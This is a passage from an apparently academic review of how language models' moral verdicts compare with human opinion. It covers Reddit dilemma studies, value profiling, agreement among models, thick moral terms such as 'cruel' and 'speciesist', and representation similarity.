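On average, the GPT models came about as close to the spread of human answers as coin tosses would have. Unlike coin tosses, they were closest where people nearly all agreed and furthest off where people were divided. A distance of 0.34 from an even split means that a model divided its answers about 84 to 16. Russo and colleagues report that where people were divided, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

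At temperature zero, where their answers barely varied, the ten models scored between 0.29 and 0.41. Always siding with the majority would have scored a better 0.25, so besides varying too little, the models must have sided with the minority on quite a few dilemmas.

### Fewer values in the reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models cited. They used a language model to extract values from every reason, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, such as honesty, privacy and family. Five annotators revised the groups.

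The ten values that models cited most made up 81.6% of their citations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so models favored mostly the same values as people but cited them far more often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' citations and 5.5% of people's.

The researchers also used entropy to measure how varied the cited values were for each dilemma. Entropy averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was wider for dilemmas that divided people.

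Some of this difference probably comes from style. About thirty strangers wrote the human reasons for each dilemma, at whatever length they liked, while the models were told to be impartial evaluators and explain concisely. A rambling comment may mention convenience or punctuality even if neither much affected the verdict.

A model that often cites a value may still give it little weight. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 US adults and 27 models to choose between pairs of actions that an AI assistant could take. In one case, a user with little in savings wants to resign after a bad day at work. The assistant can write the resignation letter at once, which respects the user's autonomy, or go through the user's finances first. Across these choices, 19.2% of people favored autonomy more often than any other value. None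 of the 23 models that answered consistently enough to include did so.

Models cited autonomy about four times as often as people did in one study, but gave it less weight than people did in the other. The studies used different models and different tasks, since excusing what someone has already done is not the same as deciding what an assistant should do. But the contrast is still a good reason not to treat how often a model cites a value as a measure of how much that value drives its verdicts.

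### Sampling values from human reasons

Russo and colleagues tried to bring the models' answers closer to people's by telling the models to answer as Reddit users of particular ages and genders. In a second version, they also gave each user's estimated political leaning. The average distances were 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, no better than for GPT models without these instructions.

Their main remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, varies the values instead:

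1. Count how often human reasons cite each of the 60 values.
2. For each topic, such as work or family, use a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way of generating random proportions) to produce a version of these frequencies that can depart moderately from the overall pattern.
3. Draw a separate value profile for each human judgment of a dilemma. One profile might give honesty a weight of 0.5, family 0.3 and privacy 0.2.
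4. Put the profile in the prompt and tell the model to judge entirely by it.

The model judges the same quarrel over many draws, each with a different profile of priorities. If a woman reads her brother's messages and discovers that he is hiding a debt, the model may excuse her under a profile that puts honesty first but condemn her under one that puts privacy first. In a clear case, most profiles should lead to the same verdict, so the method need not create disagreement where people agree.

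The average distance fell from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. For the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The top ten values' share of citations fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and the entropy rose to 0.52.

Randomness alone would not explain the overall gain, since a coin flip scores 0.26. The researchers also tried profiles made from six broad moral foundations, including loyalty/betrayal, but these brought no improvement, which suggests that the more specific values matter. However, the value frequencies came from all the human reasons in the dataset, so every dilemma in the test had also been used to build the method.

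The figure of 0.05 for divided dilemmas also seems too low. Even if a model's chance of answering "acceptable" exactly matched the human share on every dilemma, sampling error from only about 32 answers per dilemma would produce an average distance of around 0.07 near an even split. A smaller reported distance needs an explanation, such as a different way of averaging across dilemmas. Over all the dilemmas, the same calculation gives a minimum of roughly 0.06, so an average of 0.08 is possible but would be close to perfect.

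### What the Reddit verdicts measure

In this comparison, commenters read the poster's own account, usually in the first person, while models read a short retelling in the third person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a change of narrator can flip a model's verdict, so some of the distance between the human and model answers may come from the retelling.

In one published retelling, a 20-year-old supervisor formally writes up her 16-year-old sister, a cashier, for breaking a rule the cashier didn't know about. The retelling omits which sister, if either, asked for a verdict, and the model is asked only whether "the main actor's behavior" was acceptable. If the model judges the cashier and commenters judged the supervisor, their verdicts will differ even if they share the same view of both sisters.

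The commenters are not a random sample of people either, because they chose to join a forum about strangers' quarrels and then to comment. In August 2026 the forum reported 2.8 million weekly visitors but only 130,000 weekly contributions. Kohli estimates that 32 judgments per dilemma is probably enough, so the makeup of the sample is a bigger worry than its size.

Commenters on the forum can also see one another's verdicts. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects people's judgments. They asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each, drawn from 135 on the forum that had received 54,827 verdicts. After giving a verdict and saying how confident they were, some participants saw what share of commenters agreed with them and could then change their answers.

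Among those who saw the split, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed sides or became less confident. In a control group that wasn't shown other people's views, 5.3% weakened. Judgments weakened more often when people learned that they were in the minority (27.3%) than in the majority (7.9%). Chen and colleagues counted comments rather than upvotes partly because upvotes tend to go to the verdict that is already leading. But someone who writes a comment may already have read many others, so comments are not independent votes either.

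We can use the same percentages to roughly compare commenters with people who answer alone. The overall rate of 15.9% implies that about 41% of participants' first verdicts sided with the Reddit minority, which on average made up only 34% of the comments. Participants who hadn't yet seen anyone else's verdict were therefore more divided than the commenters, or divided along different lines. Part of the gap may be due to who took the survey, since most participants were English speakers recruited online and their average age was 39. If seeing other verdicts does make Reddit commenters look more united than people who judge alone, a model that always gives the same answer is further from human opinion than its Reddit score suggests.

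A count of verdicts also leaves out how sure people are. In one of the 135 posts, the poster had called a friend fat after the friend called them a twig, and commenters split 54 to 46 against the poster. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how certain each comment sounded. It classed 39% of the majority's comments as certain, compared with 90% of the minority's. Ratings like these could help researchers tell borderline cases from firm disagreements.

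### One judge and a population

A more basic objection to measuring distance is that nearly everyone with a firm opinion would score badly. If a researcher could ask one commenter about the same quarrel 32 times, and the commenter forgot their earlier answers, they would probably say much the same thing each time. Against a 55–45 split, they would score 0.45 or 0.55, depending on which side they took. Yet nobody thinks a judge should acquit 45% of the time because 45% of the public would.

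The gap between a model's answers and the spread of human answers matters because one model advises many people. If 100 people with the same problem each ask a different friend, they may hear both answers in roughly the proportions that people hold them, but if they all ask the same model, they may all get the same answer. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give this reason for measuring the gap. They treat the gap as a diagnosis and do not argue that an assistant should choose its advice by sampling from people's answers.

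If a model sampled its answers from the spread of human answers, two workers with identical contracts could ask whether their employer is exploiting them and get opposite answers. If three in ten people in the copied population approved of beating servants, the model would approve of it in its answers to three in ten users. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that somebody has to choose which population to copy, that public opinion may contain the prejudices of an unequal society, and that it changes over time.

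*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other ways to respond to a split, including seeking consensus, letting the user choose, and protecting whichever group would do worst, and points out that each rests on different moral priorities. Russo and colleagues suggest putting several perspectives into one reply, since most users ask only once. For the factory, that could mean giving the main reasons on each side. A test that accepts only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" might be unable to score such a reply, even if it represented the disagreement well.

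### Whether newer models come closer

Newer models have surpassed all those in the original comparison, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote 2,262 requests for advice about matters such as empathy and assertiveness. For each request, ten people chose between two possible actions, and each model gave 20 free-form answers at temperature 1, with an instruction to recommend only one action.

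Where people split evenly, many models had a distance close to 0.5, the largest possible. On average, more than 91% of a model's answers to each of these requests recommended the same action. The distance is larger than the 0.34 for GPT models on Reddit dilemmas, but the instruction to commit and the different subject make the two numbers hard to compare. A panel of ten people is also small, and one drawn from a population that splits 70–30 will split five to five about one time in ten.

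Leading models went against strong human agreement in 15–20% of cases. In one case, a manager who is frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit this fear to an equally frightened team. Nine out of ten people advised hiding it, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

Mitic and colleagues compared older and newer versions within six families of models, using the four scenarios that set autonomy against another value. The weight on autonomy fell in five of the six families. The oldest Gemini model chose autonomy in 23 of 72 consistent answers, and the newest in none of 77. Grok was the exception, rising from 11 of 77 to 27 of 73. In a scenario about satire, 74% of people favoured autonomy, but most models chose the other side. At least on this value, most newer models have moved further from the spread of human answers.

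*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared the answers of models and people to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers followed human judgments fairly well, but they varied less and leaned towards governments and corporations. "Reasonable" is arguably a thick term, so it is closer to "exploitative" than "acceptable" is. If models lean the same way when judging what is "exploitative", they could favour the factory owner, though the study did not test that word.

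Variation in a model's answers does not necessarily reflect both sides of a dispute. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models' probabilities with the proportions of people choosing each option, and found that models that matched people's labels more often did not always give more accurate probabilities. Some models seemed indecisive because their answers varied randomly rather than because the case was ambiguous. Such a model could match a 50–50 split among people by chance.

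*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models match the spread of a population's answers more accurately when asked to estimate it directly than when their own answers are sampled repeatedly. So a model may be able to predict a disagreement that its own verdicts do not show. But the estimates are far from reliable. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas. A perfect prediction scored 100, and one no better than treating every option as equally popular scored 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On roughly the same scale, the sampled verdicts on Reddit dilemmas would score about 0 for GPT models, 12 for the panel and 68 for the value profiles.

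Better prompting also helps. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tested prompting a model to consider a survey question from several perspectives within each demographic group. On questions where no answer had more than 60% support, this method came closer to the human distribution than asking directly. Russo and colleagues got no such benefit from describing the age and gender of Reddit users. Perhaps demographic groups differ more over survey questions than over family quarrels, or perhaps the newer method works because it allows people in the same group to disagree. In the factory case, allowing such disagreement would mean asking for the views of several factory workers instead of "the worker's view".

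## Measuring agreement among models

Suppose five models all say that the factory's $6 wage is exploitative. If nearly everyone who reads the story says the same, the models' agreement is unremarkable, because almost any five competent speakers would agree. But if people split 55 to 45, five people picked at random would all say yes only 5% of the time (0.55⁵) and all say no 2% of the time (0.45⁵), so they would be unanimous on about 7% of such cases.

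| How people split | Chance that five random people are unanimous |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 6% |
| 55–45 | 7% |
| 70–30 | 17% |
| 80–20 | 33% |
| 90–10 | 59% |
| 95–5 | 77% |

If five models answer like randomly chosen people, a researcher should therefore expect them to agree unanimously on about seven of 100 cases that each split people 55 to 45. Unanimous verdicts on twenty of them would be surprising. With only 20 such cases, the researcher should expect one or two unanimous verdicts, and would get three or more by chance about 15% of the time.

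Models could exceed these figures simply because they all lean toward the same verdict, whatever the case. Russo and colleagues found that models often settled on "acceptable" where Reddit users were divided. If five models each called 80% of disputed cases acceptable, with no tendency to pick the same cases, they would be unanimous on 33% of them. Alpha corrects for this lean, but a plain count of unanimous verdicts doesn't.

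Each model might also have learned which answer is more popular. In that case, unanimous models should nearly always side with the majority. By contrast, when five people drawn at random from a population split 55–45 are unanimous, they take the minority's side about 27% of the time. The side the models took is therefore worth recording, along with whether they agreed.

### People's agreement against models' agreement

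| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | The models probably know how people use the word. If they all contradict people, they share an unusual standard or a mistake. | At least one model has misread the case, has an unusual standard or gives unstable answers. |
| **People are divided** | Something beyond the ordinary use of the word has brought the models together. | The models may apply rival standards, as people do, or may be answering more or less at random. |

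Agreement among models most needs explaining in cases that divide people, though there is little to explain if models rarely agree on them. There are three main explanations for such agreement. The models may share an evaluation, meaning that they respond to the same features of a case as reasons for or against the act. They may share training, because their texts, methods or ancestry overlap. Or training and prompting may have suppressed disagreement by removing verdicts that people can reasonably hold.

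Models' agreement on cases where people agree is well documented. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* reports kappas of about 0.85 between leading models and the majority of human annotators. The models' labels matched one another even more closely, though this does not extend to the reasons they gave. Measuring agreement on cases that divide people requires human votes on those same cases, which several of the best-known comparisons of models lack.

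### The ambiguous half of MoralChoice

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models on the MoralChoice scenarios. They asked about each scenario in six forms, using three wordings and both orders of the two actions. In the clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, most models chose the action that the annotators preferred. The main exceptions were very small models, some of which changed their answers when the wording changed.

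In the ambiguous scenarios, most models showed no clear preference for one action, as the researchers had expected. Seven models did, with their answers splitting on average about 80 to 20 in favour of one action.

Scherrer and colleagues then correlated the probabilities of choosing each action among models that were both confident and consistent across wordings. Every pair among OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 had a correlation of at least 0.75. None of these four models had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in another group, which consisted of open-source models and two from the company AI21.

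If two models gave only firm answers and chose each option half the time, a correlation of 0.75 would mean they made the same choice in about 88% of scenarios. A correlation of 0.28 would mean they did so in 64%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

All four models agreed on a scenario close to a case of betrayal, in which your best friend at work has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's contributions and won't admit it to the boss. They favoured telling the colleague over keeping quiet. They also agreed that you should refuse to help your terminally ill mother end her life, and that a revolutionary should fight on against an oppressive regime despite the deaths this would cause.

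The four models agreed far more than chance would predict, but two of them came from the same company, and the comparison left out models that wavered. People may also largely agree about these scenarios. If 90% of people would tell the colleague, it is unsurprising that the models agree on that scenario.

### Low agreement on Reddit quarrels

Models agreed much less on posts from the Reddit forum about personal quarrels, for which human votes are available. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts to judge using the forum's five possible verdicts. Alpha for pairs of models ranged from −0.64 to 0.33. A negative alpha means less agreement than chance would produce.

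The lowest agreement figures come from two small models. Llama 2 7B blamed the poster 79% of the time, and Mistral 7B mostly blamed everyone or no one. But even among the four commercial models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2), alpha was only 0.13 to 0.33. Random variation doesn't explain the low agreement, at least for GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, whose alphas across repeated runs were 0.85 and 0.89.

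The models gave the same verdict more often than these alphas suggest. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 each sided with the poster in nearly 90% of posts, and their alpha of 0.33 implies they gave the same verdict on about 85%. But they agreed only modestly on which posts were the exceptions.

In one post, a woman's sister, who has social anxiety, asked her to go into a shop and buy an emergency contraceptive pill. The woman told her to get it herself. The top comment called this a "cruel power play". GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also blamed the woman, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 sided with her, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed no one, and Gemma 7B blamed both sisters. The researchers chose this example because it drew so many different verdicts. Typically, three to five of the seven models agreed.

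Models also tended to agree with one another on the posts where commenters agreed. When more models blamed the poster, a larger share of commenters did too, on average, and the same was true when models sided with the poster. This is evidence against the idea that models always agree however divided people are, though all seven models are now old and three were small even at the time.

### Five newer models, with and without reasoning

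In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Madur, an independent researcher, tested more recent models from five companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios, mostly by saying whether an act was permissible. It judged each scenario three times in an instant mode and three times in a "thinking" mode, in which it wrote out reasoning before answering. Madur took the majority of the three answers in each mode as the model's verdict.

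The 100 scenarios included 15 versions of the trolley problem, 25 items based on the five moral foundations and ten contemporary dilemmas. Another 20 formed ten pairs that worded the same case differently, and the remaining 30 formed ten triplets that changed a person's age, race or similar characteristic. Counting each pair or triplet as one case leaves 70 separate cases.

Overall agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. All five models gave the same instant-mode verdict on 79 scenarios. Five people chosen at random would be unanimous that often only if about 95% of the population gave the same verdict.

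Madur then looked at the other 21 scenarios separately. On these, alpha was 0.08 in instant mode, which is close to chance. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, and that limits how high alpha can be. With five models and two possible verdicts, any disagreement is a 4–1 or 3–2 split. Six of the ten pairs of models agree in a 4–1 split, and four agree in a 3–2 split. Pairwise agreement in such a set therefore can't exceed 60%, which caps alpha at about 0.21 however closely the models agree on other scenarios.

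The models' disagreements were also milder than the figure of 0.08 suggests. On the 21 scenarios that divided them, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, which implies fifteen 4–1 splits and six 3–2 splits. So at least four of the five models agreed on 94 of the 100 scenarios. Each model was the lone dissenter at least once. For example, only Gemini would push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five workers.

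Alpha on the 21 scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning switched on, but the 95% interval for the change, −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. A test on those counts gave a p-value of 0.026, which Madur says would not be significant after correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

Some of the rise in agreement would probably have happened without thinking mode. If a researcher picks cases because models disagreed on them in one batch of answers, any unstable verdicts will tend to produce less disagreement in the next batch. Agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, and it did on four, with one model dissenting in each. With thinking mode, there were about 27 more agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios and 16 fewer on the unanimous ones. A second batch of instant answers would have shown how much of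 this change was due to reasoning.

The amount of "thinking" also differed greatly between models. Claude averaged 33 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Claude changed its verdict on one scenario in 100, and Qwen on nine in 100.

The study does not show how models behave on cases that people dispute, because Madur collected no human verdicts. The 21 scenarios that divided the models may not divide people, and the 79 unanimous ones may include many that people argue about. The paper's discussion names gene editing of embryos, autonomous weapons and predictive policing among the hard scenarios, but the appendix listing all 21 includes only one of the ten contemporary dilemmas, the one about racing to build powerful AI. If the appendix is right, the five models agreed on the other nine.

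Madur gives no separate alpha for loyalty/betrayal or care/harm, although the 25 moral foundations items include five on each. Models disagreed on eight of the 25, and the published list doesn't show which foundation each of the eight belongs to. Their titles suggest that one is about animal research and another about a parent's crimes. Only Qwen rejected the animal research, and only GPT-5.5 answered "permissible" in the item about the parent.

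The case closest to betrayal is about a friend's fraud, which Madur presented in two wordings. The models were unanimous on one wording, and a single model dissented on the other. The same happened with a case about a transplant, so in both cases unanimity depended on the wording.

### Choosing an action and labelling a case

Models can appear to disagree much more when they are given tasks to carry out. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench (2026), in which Benedict Brady gave models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI 100 ethically difficult tasks. In one, a head of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and in another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three models scored each response by majority vote on whether it followed duties or aimed at the best outcome.

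Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would have violated a duty. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-oriented of the leading models and carried out ethically charged requests that others refused, though The Decoder gives no comparable percentage for it. Claude differed most from the others over honesty, often refusing outright tasks that would have broken a norm.

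This can be consistent with Madur's finding that five models mostly agree, because the two studies asked for different things. Labeling a case only requires judging whether handing over the data would betray the customers' trust. An assistant asked to hand it over must also decide how far to defer to its user, whether the user might have permission that nobody mentioned, and what else it could offer to do. Grok could therefore agree with Claude that the disclosure is a betrayal and still send the file.

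Two models might also both refuse to send it for different reasons, one because it counts the disclosure as a betrayal and the other because its developer tells it to be careful with personal data. Anthropic's published principles for Claude set standards of honesty well above those of ordinary human ethics, so part of the gap comes from a decision about how an assistant should behave.

Instructions also moved the models. When Brady's prompts told them to reason from duties or from outcomes, Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most.

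*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found gaps like those in Philosophy Bench. It used more than 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve leading models to put one value ahead of another, and found systematic differences between model families. These scenarios, like Brady's, deliberately set worthwhile aims against each other, so they should bring out more disagreement than a random sample of users' requests would.

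### Convergence where people are known to be divided

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, come closest to filling in the whole two-by-two table. They wrote 42 stories in which two to four people have competing claims to the same thing. In one, somebody forges a sword from another person's iron. They asked 108 people in China and 24 model configurations from several developers to divide 100 points among the claimants. Each configuration answered five times.

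For each story the researchers checked whether the answers clustered around one shared view, formed two or more distinct camps, or were simply scattered.

| Pattern of answers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One shared view | 18 stories | 28 stories |
| Distinct camps | 14 stories | 5 stories |
| Scattered | 10 stories | 9 stories |

People had a shared view on 18 stories and no shared view on 24. Models had a shared view on 28, but not on one of the 18 where people agreed. At most 17 of the 28 were therefore stories on which people agreed, so models agreed on at least 11 (46%) of the 24 stories that divided people, and possibly on many more.

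In the sword case, one group of people gave the smith about 14 points and a larger group gave him about 70. The models converged on 70, matching the larger group. In the case of a tent that two partners had shared, one group of people gave the buyer everything and another split the tent almost evenly. The models converged on about 70 points for the buyer, which matched neither group.

The exception was a case about a piece of amber. One person uncovers it, a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and someone else later finds and takes it. People agreed that it belonged entirely to the later finder, while the models split into two groups, one giving the later finder about 40 points and the other about 70.

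The points system probably increased agreement among the models, because they divided ownership much more evenly than people did, and near-equal divisions produce similar scores. If one model gives a claimant 60 points and another gives 45, they differ by only 15, yet they would name different owners if they had to choose one. Two people who each give everything to a different claimant differ by 100. Part of the models' agreement therefore comes from a shared habit of dividing the points fairly evenly, which a yes-or-no question about exploitation would not allow.

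The models' agreement also hid a difference between how models and people responded to the facts. When the raw material changed from grass to gold, people cut the maker's share by 43 points on average and models cut it by 21. The stories differed in other ways, so the value of the material may not account for the whole gap.

Models also agree on some public controversies. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of positions on controversial issues, lists 26 on which all the tested models took the same side. On average, the models opposed the death penalty in 82% of their answers and supported medical aid in dying in 99%. This support is compatible with the refusal of the four models in MoralChoice to help a dying mother end her life, because people can support a legal medical service without being willing to provide the help themselves. The list doesn't show how often models agree on issues that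 seriously divide people, because it leaves out the issues on which they disagreed and includes minor ones such as golf and Pokémon Go.

The nearest evidence on cruelty and betrayal concerns severity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short stories about wrongdoing with average human ratings from 2015. On average, the models rated violations of loyalty less severely than people did, and violations of care, which include causing suffering, more severely. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about loyalty. If these tendencies carry over to verdicts, models may agree that one disputed case is cruel and that another is not a betrayal, even if they would rank a set of betrayals differently.

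Language models partly agree on disputed cases. On stories that divided their human participants, Xiao and colleagues found a level of agreement among models that randomly chosen people would almost never reach, so it needs an explanation. But older models disagreed about many Reddit quarrels, and newer ones disagree when they have to act. None of these studies asked both people and models whether a case counts as cruelty, exploitation or betrayal, so the share of such disputed cases on which current models agree is still unknown.

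## Whether models that use the same word share an evaluation

Two models can both call the $6 factory wage exploitative without sharing an evaluation of it. One may treat the owner's huge share of the gain as a reason against the deal. The other may produce the word because people often write it after similar stories, yet answer "acceptable" when a user asks whether the deal is wrong.

To check whether models that use the same word share an evaluation, researchers can compare the grounds the models give for using it, ask them separately whether the word applies and whether the act is wrong, or compare how the models process the case internally.

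### Comparing grounds

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and colleagues had three people and seven models judge 500 items from ETHICS. For most of the items, the people and models also chose the reasons for their judgments from a fixed list. The list for everyday wrongdoing had ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect, and a judge could choose several.

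The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority's label on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' principles by dividing the number of principles both ticked by the number at least one ticked. If one judge ticks harm and honesty and another ticks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, for an overlap of 0.33.

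| Overlap in principles | Leading models with one another | People with one another | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 0.687 | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.478 | 0.265 | 0.235 |

The last two columns are close. On everyday wrongdoing, a model's principles overlapped with a person's about five sixths as much as two people's principles overlapped with each other. People who agree that an act is wrong often disagree about why, so low overlap between people and models is weak evidence that the models evaluate acts in an unusual way. The figure of 0.687 is more surprising, because it means the leading models' reasons resembled one another far more than people's did.

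Part of that resemblance may come from how many boxes each judge ticks. If one person ticks only harm and another ticks harm and respect, their overlap is 0.5, even if both think harm is the main objection. Models that all tick two boxes would tend to overlap more than people who tick anywhere from one to four.

The models' ticking habits don't explain which principles they preferred, though. In the items about duties, promise-keeping was people's most common choice, at 26.9% of selections. Models chose it much less and favoured the principles of harm, respect and justice. In everyday wrongdoing, respect made up 25.7% of the leading models' selections and 18.4% of people's. This could matter for betrayal, because a model that objects to a broken confidence as disrespectful might overlook one that somebody broke politely.

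In one item, a driver who is asked about paying at a toll booth says there is no need to pay because the car is stolen. All three people and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. The models seem to have condemned the theft, while most of the people assessed the excuse. How often a model matches people's labels also doesn't predict how closely its reasons resemble theirs. Claude and Gemini matched the majority label almost equally often, but Gemini's reasons were much further from the human pattern.

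These items provide little evidence about disputed cases. Machidon and colleagues deliberately chose short, clear items from a dataset whose makers had already removed most of the disputed ones. Any two people gave the same label about 88% of the time. The researchers also warn that the reasons a model gives may not have caused its verdict, and their answer format seems to have put the label before the reasons.

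Changing the facts of a case, as the variants of the factory story do, gives better evidence of a model's grounds than asking the model to explain its judgment. Suppose two models call the factory exploitative, and both explain that the owner takes unfair advantage of poor workers. If only one still calls it exploitative once the government pays every adult $10 a day, the models probably apply different standards.

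### Asking for the label and the moral verdict separately

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models, in separate questions, whether each of 1,003 remarks was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. They define "speciesist" as discriminating on the basis of species, and they regard all the remarks, which make up their test SpeciesismBench, as speciesist.

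On average, the models called 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% wrong, so they must have called at least 52% speciesist without judging them wrong. Models that used the label at similar rates also differed in their verdicts. GPT-4.1 called 98.7% of the remarks speciesist and Llama 3.3 70B called 96.3% speciesist, which means they gave the same label to roughly 95% or more. But GPT-4.1 judged 30% of the remarks wrong and Llama judged 53% wrong. Researchers who asked only for the label would have found almost complete agreement and missed a disagreement about nearly a quarter of the remarks.

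Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the models recognise speciesism but fail to condemn it. This depends on what "speciesist" means. If it is a thick word like "cruel", then calling a remark speciesist already implies some criticism, and the models' answers are at least odd. If it only describes treating animals differently because of their species, a person can apply it and see nothing to criticise. The philosopher Carl Cohen used it this way in 1986 when, defending animal experiments, he called himself a speciesist and argued that speciesism was essential to right conduct. It is hard to imagine anyone defending experiments by calling himself cruel and arguing that cruelty was essential to right conduct. "Speciesist" seems to be thick for many critics of farming and merely descriptive for some of its defenders, which makes it a poor stand-in for "cruel" or "exploitative".

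The remarks, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote under instructions not to be too obvious, are also a problem. One example is "My new boots are made from genuine buffalo hide, they're so durable." The speaker doesn't compare buffalo with any other species, so a reader has to supply the discrimination. It is also unclear whether a model should judge killing buffalo for leather or being pleased with one's boots, and someone could think only the first is wrong. People who see nothing wrong with leather will think "acceptable" is the right answer in either case.

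The 86% score is also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted every remark in the set as speciesist. A model that answered "speciesist" to anything mentioning an animal would score 100%. The set would need to include remarks that aren't speciesist, such as praise for a neighbour's rescued donkey, to show that the models could tell the difference. Nobody put the same two questions to a sample of the public, so people might show just as large a gap.

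Although the models called nearly all the uses of animals speciesist, they judged some much more harshly than others. They judged remarks about using animals for meat wrong 28% of the time, compared with 30% for leather, 38% for hunting and 49% for fur. This order roughly matches how controversial the practices are in Western countries. When four models had to continue sentences about killing or eating animals, they refused 95% of the time if the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but elaborated neutrally or approvingly 59% of the time if it was a pig, cow or chicken.

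### Using a thick word and withdrawing the criticism

Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick word like "rude" can be separated from the evaluation, and they have mostly relied on their own sense of which sentences sound contradictory. Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts*, asked ordinary speakers. Participants rated how contradictory it sounded when someone used a thick word and then took back the evaluation, for instance by calling Tom's behaviour rude and adding that this wasn't meant as anything negative about him.

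Willemsen reports in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy* that people found the evaluation in thick words harder to withdraw than a hint but easier to withdraw than part of a word's literal meaning. Someone who says "There is the door" as a hint to leave can deny the hint without contradiction, but someone who calls a man a bachelor can't deny having said that he is unmarried.

Withdrawing the criticism in a negative word sounded much more contradictory than withdrawing the praise in a positive word, which people could do fairly easily. Willemsen and Reuter attribute this to different social norms for praising and criticising. "Cruel", "exploitative" and "betrayal" are all negative, so if models use them as people do, the criticism in them should be hard to withdraw. Bianca Cepollaro, a philosopher who commented on the experiments, warns that both sides of the philosophical dispute can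 explain the intermediate ratings with an extra assumption. Even if the dispute remains unsettled, the ratings provide a human pattern to compare models against.

A follow-up by Willemsen and Judith Martens makes the gap in SpeciesismBench look less strange. In their example, a speaker calls what Jim did cruel but adds that this doesn't mean he should have acted differently. People found this even less contradictory than denying a hint. That seems reasonable, because a coach who tells a teenager that she will never play professionally may be cruel and still be right to tell her. But the result is weaker than it looks, because declining to say that Jim should have acted differently is not the same as saying that he acted rightly.

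A model that calls an act cruel but denies that it is wrong may judge that something outweighs the cruelty. A researcher could test this by asking, in separate conversations, whether the act was cruel, whether anything about it was bad, and whether the person should have acted differently. A "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the other two would suggest that the model uses "cruel" without its usual criticism. The researcher could then show the model a sentence that combines its answers, such as "Keeping the sow in the crate is cruel, but there is nothing bad about it", and ask whether it sounds contradictory. The models in SpeciesismBench never had to compare their two answers.

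### Comparing representations

The third approach compares the models' internal processing. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a representation. Researchers treat this list as the coordinates of a point, so that texts the model processes in similar ways lie close together. They then compare how the points are arranged in each model. They can't compare the coordinates directly, because the tenth number in one model has nothing to do with the tenth number in another.

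Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these arrangements are becoming more alike. They hypothesized that neural networks with different designs, training objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Text and photographs are like different shadows of the same world, and a network that predicts either one well enough may recover the structure behind both.

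To measure the similarity, they used a method based on nearest neighbours:

1. Give both models the same set of items.
2. For each item, find the few items that lie closest to it in each model.
3. Count how many of these neighbours the two models have in common, and divide by the number of neighbours.
4. Average the result over all the items.

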